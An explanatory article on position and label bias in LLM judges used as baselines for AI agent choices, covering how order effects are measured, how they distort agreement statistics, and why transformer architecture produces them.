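# Position bias in LLM scores used as baselines for agent decisions

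## What an LLM score is and how option order enters it

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) used as an evaluator. It reads one or more options, such as products, answers to a question or possible moves in a game, and returns a score or a choice. Some researchers use this output as an LLM baseline, which they compare with the decisions of an agent. An agent is a language model that takes actions such as buying or replying. Position bias is a judge's systematic tendency to favour the option in a particular position, such as the first.

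A shopping assistant with two product pages open is told to put the better product in the cart. It might pick product A when A's page comes first, then pick product B when the pages are swapped and nothing else changes. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, ran a version of this trial in a realistic web shop, using 50 pairs of products close in price and rating. The small model GPT-4.1 Nano almost always behaved this way, and its chance of choosing a product was 88.8 percentage points higher when it viewed that product first. Someone who saw only the first trial would record a preference for A, but the two trials together show the effect of the order and almost nothing about the products.

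### Three ways of asking for a score

In their survey *From Generation to Judgment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write the LLM judge as a function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), which takes n candidates and returns a result R. The judgment is pointwise with one candidate, pairwise with two and listwise with more. The result can be a score for each candidate, a ranking or a selection.

The number of candidates shown to the model and the form of the result are separate decisions. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined a judging prompt that shows two answers together and asks for a score from 1 to 10 for each. The model gives these scores with both answers in view and in a fixed order, so they are not independent grades, although they look like them. A pointwise score, properly speaking, is a score for an option that the model saw alone.

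Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, point out that when candidates are compared in pairs, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Eight products make 28 pairs, or 56 prompts if every pair appears in both orders. Grading one answer at a time takes fewer prompts, but it may miss subtle differences, and the absolute scores are likely to shift when the judge model changes. So a researcher who wants to distinguish similar options has a reason to show them side by side, which is also the format where order can affect the result most.

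A pairwise prompt has only two possible orders, so a second call with the options swapped covers both. Some prompts let the judge declare a tie, but a forced choice makes the model pick one of the listed options. If it rates them equally, its choice has to depend on something other than their merits. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which two job candidates have exactly the same adjectives in a different order. ChatGPT picked the candidate whose good qualities came first in 65.5% of trials and the other in 31%. Claude refused to choose every time, saying the candidates were the same, an answer that a strict forced choice would rule out. Swapping the two candidates would not have removed the order effect in ChatGPT's choices, because it came from the order of adjectives within each description.

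Eight products can be listed in 40,320 orders, too many to test. It can also be unclear which option counts as "first". Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, showed shopping agents eight products in two rows of four. All three main models favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 leaned towards the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 towards the middle two. A judge's preference between two options may also depend on which other options are in the list. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tests whether a preference between A and B reverses when a third option, C, is replaced by a fourth, D. It keeps A and B in the same order in both lists to limit the influence of position. Without that precaution, the effect of changing the other options would be mixed with the effect of position, since dropping an option from a list also moves up everything after it.

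Position bias often affects pointwise scoring too, even though the judge sees only one option at a time. Many pointwise prompts contain a rubric that lists what each score means, and choosing a score from that list is itself a multiple-choice question. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested this by rotating a five-point rubric through ten orderings, so that every score appeared in every place exactly twice. A judge that attends only to the text would give the same score under every ordering, and so would pick each place 20% of the time. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first place, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%.

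The same study found that the order of the criteria has a separate effect when one prompt asks for several scores, such as coherence, relevance and fluency. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) had already reported anchoring in such prompts, meaning that later scores tend to be closer to earlier ones.

These seemingly small shifts can change which candidate ranks first. In tests by Xu and colleagues, reordering the rubric alone did so on 15% to 41% of prompts. All six judges were open-weight models, and one of them, GPT-OSS-120B, spread its choices almost evenly, so the range does not apply to every judge. Even so, scoring each option separately does not guarantee that a pointwise baseline is free of order effects.

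### Place and label

Options in a prompt usually have labels, such as "A" and "B", "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2", or "Left" and "Right". The labels normally stay in place when the options are swapped, so whichever option comes second is B. A model that answers "A" in both orders may prefer the first position or the letter A, and the swap cannot distinguish the two. Another common check, which moves the right answer of a test question to A, B, C and D in turn, has the same limitation, as *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges of its own experiment.

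In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of an option's letter from the effect of its position. For each letter, they computed the share of questions the model got right when the correct answer had that letter. They measured bias as the standard deviation of these shares. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that B might label the first option, lowered it only to 5.1. Removing the letters and having the model write out its chosen option lowered it to 1.0. They concluded that the bias came mainly from the letters, which they called "token bias", and less from position. Some models, including llama-30B, still showed a pronounced position effect.

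*When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) challenges that conclusion. It repeated the shuffling test and judged it inconclusive because the change in bias varied so much between models. It then replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural sequence. The models were still biased towards particular symbols, and shuffling the symbols changed the bias unpredictably. On this evidence, labels matter, but nobody has a general figure for how much of an order effect they cause.

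For a single judge, it can be quite clear whether the bias comes from an answer's label or its position. When Zheng, Chiang and colleagues renamed the two assistants in their prompt, the share of cases in which the early model Claude-v1 favoured the first answer fell from 75.0% to 11.2%. For GPT-4, it fell only from 30.0% to 28.7%. Claude-v1 had mostly been favouring the name "Assistant A", while GPT-4 had been favouring the first position.

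An ordinary swap changes both the place and the label of each option, so it measures their combined effect. That is enough to test whether a verdict is stable. The distinction between position and label effects starts to matter when someone applies a result from one layout to another. For example, we can infer little about a shop page that has no letters from a bias towards the letter A. The labels "Left" and "Right" describe the options' places, so an experimenter cannot separate label from place without misdescribing the layout.

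An option's name can also work like a label. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) treats alphabetical order as a bias, along with position. It suggests that the wording of the question can strengthen this bias, since "Which item would you select first?" may favour names early in the alphabet more than "Which item do you prefer?" does.

### What a baseline is for

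Most decisions that people hand to agents, such as choosing a stapler, have no answer key. A researcher who wants to call an agent's choice good, odd or unlike a human's therefore needs a baseline to compare it with. A language model's verdict is cheap and always available, and it can serve as that baseline in three ways.

One is as a reference for the best action. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) has a model choose between simulated ways of running an emergency department, each described by two outcomes. From the choices the study estimates how much each outcome counts, and the ratio becomes the weight in a formula for ranking the set-ups. In its simplest form, such a model of choice reads

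log-odds of choosing the first option = a + b₁Δ₁ + b₂Δ₂,

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences between the two options on the two outcomes, b₁/b₂ is the relative weight, and a is the pull of being first. Suppose an analyst leaves out a, and the set-up with the shorter waiting time usually comes first. The pull of first place will then pass for a concern about waiting. The study includes a term for presentation order, and it also checks its model's predictions against a benchmark that knows only the order. If that benchmark predicted the choices equally well, the weights would mean very little.

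A baseline can also record the model's own preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) makes each model choose between every pair of items in four sets, using four wordings of the question and both orders. Two of the sets, on populations and half-lives, have true answers. The other two, on jokes and moral dilemmas, are more subjective, so a reversal there need not mean that the model has a fact wrong. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the options were $3,000 and a car, but chose the same option in both orders when the sum was $10,000 or $1,000. The paper interprets the constant "A" as the way a model with no preference answers a question that allows no tie. A researcher who used only one order would have recorded a preference for whichever option came first.

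The third use of an LLM score is to stand in for a human choice, which was the original case for LLM judges. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues proposed strong models as a surrogate for human raters, who are slow and expensive, and reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tests the premise on purchases, using pairs of neighbouring steps on a ladder from budget to luxury versions of the same product. Complete indifference to order may not be the right target for a stand-in, because people show order effects too. The baseline should match the human effect in direction and size. In the web-shop experiment of Cherep and colleagues, people who faced the same pairs showed an order effect of 4 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

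### The discovery papers of 2023

Three papers from 2023 made answer order a standard concern. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues named position bias among the limitations of LLM judges and measured it on pairs of answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question. When the two answers were swapped, GPT-4's verdicts were consistent in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5's in 46.2% and Claude-v1's in 23.8%. They acknowledged that the test was hard, since even a person could not always have told the two answers apart.

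Wang and colleagues showed that the order of two answers could alone decide which model won. They compared answers from ChatGPT and Vicuna-13B, an open model, on 80 questions, with ChatGPT as the judge. Vicuna won 2.5% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 82.5% when it came second. Swapping the order changed the verdict on 66 of the 80 questions. With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna did better when its answer came first, winning 51.3% of the comparisons, than when it came second, winning 23.8%. The prompt for both judges included an explicit instruction not to let the order affect the judgment.

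Most of GPT-4's inconsistency disappeared when it compared Vicuna with a weaker model, Alpaca-13B. Vicuna won 92.5% of the time in either position, and only 4 of 80 verdicts changed when the order was swapped. GPT-4's reversals were concentrated among pairs whose scores were within a point of each other.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) found the same weakness in tests that do have right answers, as they report in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*. Reordering the options of one common-sense question changed GPT-4's answer from "hen house" to "outside of bedroom window". Across five sets of questions, the gap in accuracy between the most and the least helpful ordering ranged from about 13 to about 75 percentage points. These gaps are extremes because the orderings were chosen using the right answers, and a random shuffle would affect accuracy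 far less. Uncertainty again played a part. When asked whether more than one option could well be right, the models answered yes for over 94% of the questions on which reordering had changed the answer.

LLM judges have changed greatly since then. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) found that the 2026 LLM judges they tested hardly ever change a verdict when two answers swap places. However, *BayesJudge* (2026) measured a strong bias towards the second answer in Claude-Haiku-4.5.

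## How order bias is measured and what it does to a comparison with an agent

An LLM judge that picks option a over option b may prefer a, or it may favour whichever option comes first. A simple model separates these two influences by measuring both in log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, while 73% has log-odds of about 1 and 27% of about −1.

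Let D be the judge's preference for a over b, in log-odds, and let d be the advantage of being first. Then

probability that a wins when it comes first = s(D + d)

probability that a wins when it comes second = s(D − d)

where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns log-odds back into a probability. A judge that favours the first place has a positive d, and a judge that favours the second has a negative one. The model assumes that d is the same whichever of the two options comes first. The study of emergency departments described earlier fitted an equation of this kind, with its constant term in the role of d.

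### What two orders reveal

Suppose a always comes first and a judge picks it in 88.1% of trials. The log-odds are 2, so D + d = 2. The judge might have no position bias (D = 2, d = 0), no preference between a and b (D = 0, d = 2), or even a preference for b (D = −1, d = 3). Sending the same prompt a thousand more times would give a more precise estimate of the sum but wouldn't separate D from d.

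Showing the pair in the other order adds a second equation. If L₁ is the log-odds that a wins when it comes first, and L₂ the log-odds that it wins when it comes second, then

D = (L₁ + L₂)/2 and d = (L₁ − L₂)/2.

*BayesJudge* proves this for judges that may also declare a tie. Ties don't affect the calculation because it uses only the odds of a against b. In the paper, the log-odds are 2θ ± 2β, where θ is the preference and β is the position term, so D = 2θ and d = 2β.

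Suppose the preference for option a is D = 0.5 and the position bias is d = 1.5. With s as the logistic function, a wins 88.1% of the time when it comes first, s(2), and 26.9% when it comes second, s(−1). The mean is 57.5%, but without position bias a would win 62.2% of the time, s(0.5). The mean is lower because the logistic curve flattens towards 100%, so coming first raises a's chance by 26 points while coming second lowers it by 35. Under this model, the mean is always on the correct side of 50% but too close to it, and a stronger bias moves it closer. With d = 4, the same preference produces a mean of 50.9%, which most people would read as indifference.

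If the order is random, 57.5% is the right forecast of how often the judge will pick a, but it understates how much the judge prefers a. Lukassen and colleagues average the two probabilities from a typed decision model, which returns a probability for each allowed answer instead of generating text. This removes the advantage of either position, but under the log-odds model it still understates the preference. Averaging the log-odds would recover D. With an ordinary judge, this takes many trials because the log-odds are infinite if a wins every time.

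Many researchers also set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero. The model then almost always gives its most likely answer. In the example, that is whichever option comes first, so a and b each win once across the two orders. The result looks exactly like a tie, even though the judge prefers a. A judge at temperature zero changes its verdict whenever d is larger than D in absolute value. How often this happens depends on both the judge and how close the options are. This fits the 2023 results for GPT-4, which reversed far fewer verdicts when one answer was clearly weaker.

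### Tie-breaking and distortion

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, distinguish two reasons why a model might choose an option for its position. Tie-breaking occurs when the model has no preference, so position decides, much as a student might answer C to every question they can't solve. Distortion occurs when position overrides a preference the model does have. They illustrate distortion with an option worth 5 to the model, another worth 5.1 and a bonus of 0.2 for being first. The model picks whichever comes first, so it takes the worse option half the time.

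Yin and colleagues call a preference robust if the same option wins in both orders at temperature zero. If the answer depends on position instead, the preference may be fragile, meaning too weak to overcome the effect of order, or the model may be indifferent. In the log-odds model, a robust preference has D larger than d, a fragile one has D smaller than d but not zero, and indifference means D = 0. Fragile preferences and indifference give the same verdicts at temperature zero, so they separate the two by sampling repeatedly at a higher temperature.

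A 50% share for each option after counterbalancing (showing each option equally often in each place) does not prove that the model is indifferent. *Utility Engineering* interprets a constant answer of "A", which produces this even split, as a sign that the model has no preference. That may be right, but a preference too weak to overcome the order bias would produce the same answers.

Tie-breaking is easier to see in typed decision models because they report their probabilities. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, three of these models always returned the first option when they gave both options the same probability. One of them, Tev1 4B, did this in 414 of 15,195 requests. The researchers counted these answers as no verdict, since otherwise an undecided model would appear to prefer whichever option came first. When a judge writes only "A" or "B", a researcher can't tell from the answer whether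 it was a tie.

Yin and colleagues regard tie-breaking as relatively harmless. That seems right for a shopper who needs one of two equally good staplers, but less so for the seller whose stapler always comes second. Tie-breaking is also a problem for a researcher who uses the choice as a baseline, because the data will then contain a preference the model doesn't have.

Letting the judge declare a tie helps, and no analysis of forced choices can fully replace it. *BayesJudge* proves that forced choices cannot reveal how often a judge would have called a tie. Suppose a judge forced to choose picks *a* 60% of the time and *b* 40%. With a tie option, it might never have called a tie, or it might have picked *a* 30% of the time, *b* 20% and a tie 50%. In a simulation that turned every true tie into a random choice, the paper's estimate of the probability of a tie was still about 10 percentage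 points too low after 1,000 comparisons.

### Rerun noise

A judge can also change its verdict when the prompt stays the same. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) sent identical prompts to four judges ten times each, with the temperature at zero and the model version fixed. Ayyagari recorded the share of the 45 possible pairs of runs in which the verdict differed. That share is 9/45, or 20%, if one verdict out of ten is different, and 25/45, or 56%, if the verdicts split five to five.

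Averaged over all items, the rate ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge and the benchmark. For the main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate was about 5% on the two benchmarks that compare pairs of answers, and about 40% among the items where its verdict ever changed. Those items are the close calls, where order also matters most. Ayyagari suspects that the noise comes from the way cloud servers group requests and round numbers, but did not test this.

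Averaging over more runs reduces random noise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments of individual items varied between runs, but its top one, top three and top five models were the same in all ten. Position bias does not average out this way, because it shifts the results in the same direction every time. In the main experiment, the reference answer always came first. A judge that always picked the first answer would have looked perfectly reliable, because its rerun flip rate would have been zero.

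Ayyagari swapped the order of the answers in a pilot with 80 prompts. On reruns, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 2.86% of its verdicts in one order and 2.89% in the other. Ayyagari took the similar rates and the unchanged overall winner as evidence that there was no position bias for that pair of models.

The match is weak evidence because rerun flip rates compare verdicts within each order, not between orders. A judge with no preference between two answers might pick answer a 90% of the time when it comes first and 10% of the time when it comes second. Its rerun flip rate would be 18% in both orders, even though only position and chance determine its choices. The unchanged winner is better evidence because it shows that position did not outweigh the difference in quality between a stronger and a weaker model. Ayyagari acknowledges that the pilot cannot exclude a position effect on near ties, which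 are pairs that the judge rates almost equally.

### Flip rate, first-pick rate and excess

The flip rate is the share of pairs whose winner changes when the options swap places. The first-pick rate is the share of trials in which the judge picks the first option listed. When the order is balanced, a judge without position bias has a first-pick rate of 50% with two options and 12.5% with eight. The excess is the share of verdicts that change on reordering minus the share that change on simple repetition.

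The table shows these measures for five imaginary judges, each of which sees every pair in both orders. All the figures are calculated from assumptions.

| Imaginary judge | Wins for a | First-pick rate | Flip rate | Changes on repetition | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| Picks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always picks the first option in half the pairs and the second in the rest | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0% | 100 |
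| Prefers a slightly, without position bias (D = 0.5, d = 0) | 62.2% | 50% | 47.0% | 47.0% | 0 |
| Prefers a slightly, with position bias (D = 0.5, d = 1.5) | 57.5% | 80.6% | 67.6% | 30.2% | 37.4 |

The first three judges all give *a* exactly half the wins, so that figure cannot distinguish a judge that picks at random from one that follows a fixed rule about position. The third judge also has a perfect first-pick rate of 50%, although order decides all its verdicts, because its errors in opposite directions cancel out. This could happen in practice, since Yin and colleagues found that models tended to favour the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor. A first-pick rate pooled over good and poor options could then be close to 50%.

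The flip rate detects that judge's bias, but it is misleading for the fourth judge, whose verdicts change in 47% of pairs by chance alone. Lukassen and colleagues found a similar problem with two of the typed decision models they tested. Tev1 4B and Solar Decide both changed 24% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places. Tev1 almost never changed a verdict on repetition, so its excess over the repetition rate was also 24 points. Solar changed nearly one in ten on repetition, so its excess was 15 points.

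To compute the excess, Lukassen and colleagues send each original prompt twice and the altered prompt once. The consistency rate, CR, is the share of verdicts that stay the same on repetition. The robustness rate, RR, is the share that stay the same after the alteration. The excess is then

E = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR.

This can understate a bias, because a change by chance can undo a change caused by the order. Suppose a judge changes 10 of 100 verdicts by chance, and the swap alone would change 20. If the two are independent, chance turns about 2 of those 20 back, which leaves 18, and also changes about 8 of the other 80. The researcher sees 26 changes after the swap and 10 on repetition, so the excess is 16 points rather than 20. If q is the share of verdicts that the swap alone would change, the general formula is

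E = q(2CR − 1).

Dividing the excess by 2CR − 1 would recover q. Lukassen and colleagues decided against this correction because chance and order are unlikely to be independent, since both probably affect the same close calls. The correction would also magnify the noise in the least consistent judges. The excess is about 18% below q for judges that repeat about 91% of their verdicts, and it equals q for a perfectly consistent judge.

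The study tests whether an excess could be due to luck by shuffling the data. If order has no effect, swapping the prompt is equivalent to repeating it, so it shouldn't matter which answer is labeled "swapped" and which "repeated". The test exchanges these labels at random within each item, repeats this 10,000 times, and counts how often the resulting excess is at least as large as the real one. Since even a reliable effect may be too small to matter, the study reports a bias only if the whole 95% interval lies above 5 points.

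The excess is a poor measure of order bias when a judge's answers are very random. If a wins with probability p₁ when it comes first and p₂ when it comes second, half the original prompts start with a, and every verdict is an independent draw, the expected excess is (p₁ − p₂)². A judge that picks a in 60% of trials when it comes first and 40% when it comes second is clearly sensitive to order. Its expected excess is only 4 points, which is below the threshold, but its first-pick rate of 60% would reveal the bias given enough trials.

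An excess measured from one starting order can even be negative. If answer a wins 60% of the time in the original order and 90% after the swap, 48% of verdicts change when the original order is repeated, but only 42% change when the order is swapped. The study's proof that the excess never overstates a bias does not cover this case, because it assumes that chance changes verdicts equally often in both orders. Here the verdicts are more consistent after the swap, when chance changes only 18% of them. An analyst who saw the negative excess might wrongly conclude that order has no effect. Lukassen and colleagues reduce this risk by putting the better answer first in half of their items.

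### Estimating the pull of place for one judge

*BayesJudge* estimates the size of the position term. Its judges return only a letter, for one of the two answers or for a tie, so log-odds can't be calculated from one pair of verdicts. The method instead pools verdicts from hundreds of pairs of answers, each judged in both orders. It gives each pair its own preference and its own tendency to end in a tie, but each judge has a single position term for all pairs. The program keeps 300 candidate values for the position terms and gives more weight to those that make the observed verdicts more likely. It also uses human ratings of the same answers to estimate the preferences.

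In the paper's simulation of 1,000 pairs, one judge had a position term of 0 and another had a term of 2.0. The method estimated these at 0.01 and 1.40. It correctly identified the biased judge and the direction of the bias, but underestimated its size by 30%. On the scale used here, the true d was 4 and the estimate was 2.8. Leaving ties aside, a judge comparing an evenly matched pair would pick the first option 98% of the time if d were 4 and 94% if it were 2.8. When the method used only one order, its estimate remained clearly wrong.

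Including the position term also improved predictions of new ratings. Fixing it at zero lowered the average predictive probability by a factor of about 1.7 in the simulation, where one judge had a very large bias by design. On real ratings of news summaries, the factor was about 1.14.

The main weakness is that this method assumes a judge has the same position term for every pair. If a judge favours the first of two good options and the second of two poor ones, as Yin and colleagues observed, a single estimate may be near zero. Estimating d separately for different levels of quality would avoid this but requires more data.

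### How order changes agreement with an agent

Suppose an agent and an LLM baseline choose between the same two options, and a researcher counts how often they pick the same one. The following two cases illustrate this with assumed numbers and a simpler rule than the log-odds model. In a fixed share of trials, a model picks whichever option comes first, and in the rest it ignores the order. Each option is equally likely to come first, and once the order is set, the agent and the baseline choose independently.

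In case 1, the options are near ties and neither model has a preference. Each follows place in 80% of trials and picks at random in the other 20%. Half of those random picks also land on the first option, so each model chooses the first option 90% of the time. If both see the same order, they agree whenever both pick the first option or both pick the second:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%.

If the researcher draws a separate random order for each model, agreement falls to 50%, the rate expected from two coin flips. The models have no preference in common, and the agreement above 50% came entirely from showing them the options in the same order.

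In case 2, both models always prefer the same option, but in 30% of trials each picks whichever option is listed first. When the preferred option is first for both, they both pick it, so they agree in 100% of trials. When it is second for both, each picks it 70% of the time, so they agree in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of trials. If both models see the same random order, agreement averages 79%. If their orders are randomized independently, each picks the preferred option in 85% of trials, and they agree in 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5%. A researcher who expects identical preferences to produce 100% agreement would conclude that the agent and the baseline often have different preferences.

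| | Same random order | Independent orders | Opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: no preferences | 82% | 50% | 18% |
| Case 2: identical preferences | 79% | 74.5% | 70% |

When both models see the same order, the pair with no preferences in common agrees more often than the pair with identical preferences. When the orders are independent, the pair with identical preferences agrees more often, as it should. The last column shows agreement when the agent always sees the reverse of the baseline's order. Agreement is lower with reversed orders than with the same order, by 64 points in case 1 and 9 points in case 2, so comparing the two can also show how much of the agreement depends on position.

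Correcting for chance doesn't necessarily help. Researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. In case 1 with a shared random order, each option wins half the time, so the agreement expected by chance is 50%. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.64, which is fairly high even though neither model prefers either option. If the researcher instead records whether each model chose the first or second position, the expected agreement is 82% and kappa is 0.

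A general formula covers both cases. Let e₁ be the increase in the agent's chance of choosing an option when that option moves from second place to first, and let e₂ be the same increase for the baseline. Compared with independent orders, a shared random order adds

e₁ × e₂ / 2

to their agreement. The order effects are 80 points each in case 1 and 30 points each in case 2, so the formula gives 32 and 4.5 points. If one model favours the first place and the other favours the second, the product is negative and the shared order makes them agree less.

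In the web-shop experiment described earlier, the order effect was 88.8 points for GPT-4.1 Nano and 4 points for people. If the effects were equally large on every pair, showing the options in the same order to two independent copies of GPT-4.1 Nano would raise their agreement by about 39 points. Doing the same with that model and a person would raise their agreement by less than 2 points. Sharing the order is therefore most misleading when the agent and the baseline have the same strong bias, as they might if a researcher uses one model for both.

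Longer lists widen the gap between agreement when models see the same order and agreement when their orders are independent. Suppose there are eight equally good options, and both models choose whichever option is in a particular position, the same one for both, 80% of the time and otherwise pick at random from all eight. They agree in 68.5% of trials if they see the same order and in 12.5% if the orders are independent.

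Most collections of options contain both near ties and easy decisions. If half the pairs are like case 1 and the two models always agree on the other half, overall agreement is 91% with a shared order and 75% with independent orders. The 91% is weaker evidence that the baseline predicts the agent than it appears, because on the near ties, where a baseline would be most useful, it predicts only the agent's response to the order.

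It is unrealistic to assume that a model chooses by position at a fixed rate, because order matters less when one option is clearly better. The log-odds model allows for this. For example, suppose two identical models have a slight preference for one option (D = 0.5) and a position bias of d = 1.5, and each samples its answer independently. They agree in 69.8% of trials when they see the options in the same order and in 51.1% when their orders are independent. Even without position bias, they would agree in only 53.0% of trials, because their answers are random. Researchers should therefore check how often the baseline agrees with itself under the same conditions before concluding that an agent differs from it.

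All of these figures also depend on the assumption that only the options and their order connect the two models' choices. Two models from the same developer may share other biases, such as a bias toward certain labels or brand names. That would raise their agreement further, and showing each model the options in a separate order would not remove the extra agreement.

### Lists sorted by quality

Position bias can also look like good judgement if the best option usually comes first. Suppose an agent picks the first of two options because of its position in 80% of trials and picks at random in the rest. It will choose the first option 90% of the time, so if the better option always comes first, it will score 90% for accuracy. An agent that judges quality correctly 85% of the time regardless of order would score lower. On the same trials, the two models in case 2 would agree with each other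 and choose the correct answer every time.

Lukassen and colleagues found that the data released with CALM, a set of judge-bias tests, always show the better answer first, so a judge that favours the first position looks accurate. They based their own tests on CALM but shuffled the answers so that the better one came first in half of the items. Shops and search engines often sort results by relevance or expected quality, so logs of agents' choices there have the same weakness unless the order sometimes varies.

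Adding an LLM baseline that sees the same sorted list doesn't solve this. If the baseline also chooses by position 80% of the time, it will appear 90% accurate and will agree with the first agent in 82% of trials. Their agreement will then seem to confirm that both are accurate. Reversing the list would reduce the accuracy of both to 10% and leave their agreement at 82%, while the agent that judges quality would still be right 85% of the time.

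## What happens inside the model when the order changes

The position term d in the log-odds model measures how strongly a judge favours a position, but it doesn't explain why. Part of the explanation is the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, which makes the order of a text affect the output. Training then determines what effect the order has in each model.

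### Why a transformer does not read a list as a set

A transformer splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token's vector with a weighted average of information from other tokens. Information moves between tokens only through attention. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to predict the next token, which for a judge may be the verdict "A" or "B".

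A rule called the causal mask stops each token from attending to later ones. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes this as turning a fully connected network into a one-way network. Without the mask or any other information about position, the model would treat a list as an unordered set.

Suppose a shopping assistant reads a page about a cheap stapler and then a page about an expensive one. The model computes the cheap stapler's vectors without any information from the second page, while the expensive stapler's vectors can include the fact that it costs twice as much. If the pages are swapped, only the cheap stapler's vectors can include the comparison. The token that produces the verdict can attend to both pages in either order, but the pages' vectors differ. Some proposed remedies therefore replace the causal mask.

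Reading in one direction seems to matter even in models without attention. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) trained networks to read a list and then recall its items in any order. A recurrent network, an older design that reads one item at a time, recalled the start of the list almost perfectly and usually began with the first item. T5, a transformer whose encoder reads in both directions, was about equally likely to begin anywhere in the list. These tests measured recall, though, and choosing from a list may work differently.

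Transformers also use position encodings to represent how far apart tokens are. ALiBi subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to the distance between tokens. RoPE rotates the query and key vectors by an angle that grows with position, which also tends to reduce the weight of distant tokens, though more gently. Within a single layer, both methods favour the option closest to the verdict, usually the last one.

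### How early text gains weight with depth

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, worked out how the mask and the position encodings interact over many layers. Their model is simpler than a real transformer because it consists only of attention, with one head per layer instead of many running in parallel. They assume that the learned matrices that set the attention scores stay below a fixed size, and that the matrices that transform the vectors don't make the vectors grow without limit. Under these assumptions, every token keeps at least a small weight on each token the mask lets it attend to.

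In a model with a causal mask and no position encoding, the first token's share of every later token's content provably approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text is about. For example, if three tokens each give equal weight to themselves and to every earlier token, the third token's vector is one third from each after one layer. The second layer averages the three vectors again, but by then half of the second token's vector comes from the first token. The first token's share of the third token's vector therefore rises to 61% after two layers, 79% after three and 99.8% after ten.

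Position encodings work against this. Let m be ALiBi's penalty per token of distance and t the number of layers after the first. The total weight on a token x places back is then roughly proportional to

C(t + x, x) × e^(−mx),

where C(t + x, x) is the number of ways to choose x items from t + x. It counts the routes that information can take from that token through the layers, and this number grows with depth. The other factor is the accumulated penalty. The weight is greatest at a distance of about t/(e^m − 1). With m = 0.8, the value in the paper's experiments, that is 8 tokens back for t = 10 and 24 tokens back for t = 30. A larger penalty moves the peak towards recent text, and more layers move it towards earlier text.

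Wu and colleagues also trained small attention networks to find the one item among eight that matched a query. When the matching item was equally likely to be in any position during training, the networks still developed a position bias, and adding layers strengthened the bias toward early positions under every encoding they tried. In another experiment, the matching item was always at either the start or the end of the list. Networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends and did worst in the middle, while a network with only the causal mask learned to favour the start. The bias therefore depended on the training data as well as the network's design.

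Real models don't collapse onto their first token, and Wu and colleagues left this mismatch as an open problem. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) attribute it to residual connections, which add each layer's output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. In their theory, attention has a weight of λ in each layer and the existing vector has a weight of 1 − λ. If λ is 0.1 in the three-token example, the last token keeps 81% of its own content after three layers, compared with 4% without residual connections. The theory predicts collapse only if the sum of the λs over infinitely many layers is infinite. A constant λ still leads to collapse eventually, but real models have a limited number of layers.

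According to this theory, the causal mask favours early text, while residual connections and most position encodings favour recent text, so text in the middle often has the least influence. Across 30 combinations of trained models and datasets, the theory's average error in predicting each token's influence was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory.

That is good evidence about influence, but not about which option a judge will choose. The first token of a judging prompt usually belongs to the instructions, so a collapse onto it would not favour the first option. More influence may not help an option either, since its flaws may count for more along with its merits. This could be why Yin and colleagues saw the lean reverse between good and poor options, although they studied the models' choices, not their internals. Neither theory covers instruction tuning, the later training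 that teaches a model to follow requests, and neither predicts whether a particular judge's d will be positive or negative.

### The pull of a label

A model can also lean towards a label before taking the options into account. In their 2023 work on multiple-choice questions, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues treat the probability of a letter as the product of two factors, scaled so that the probabilities add up to 100%. One is the model's prior for the letter, and the other is its belief about the option's content. With two options, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

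log-odds of answering "A" = preference for the content + prior for the letter A over B.

The prior plays the same role as d. The PriDe correction estimates the prior from a few reordered questions and removes it from the rest.

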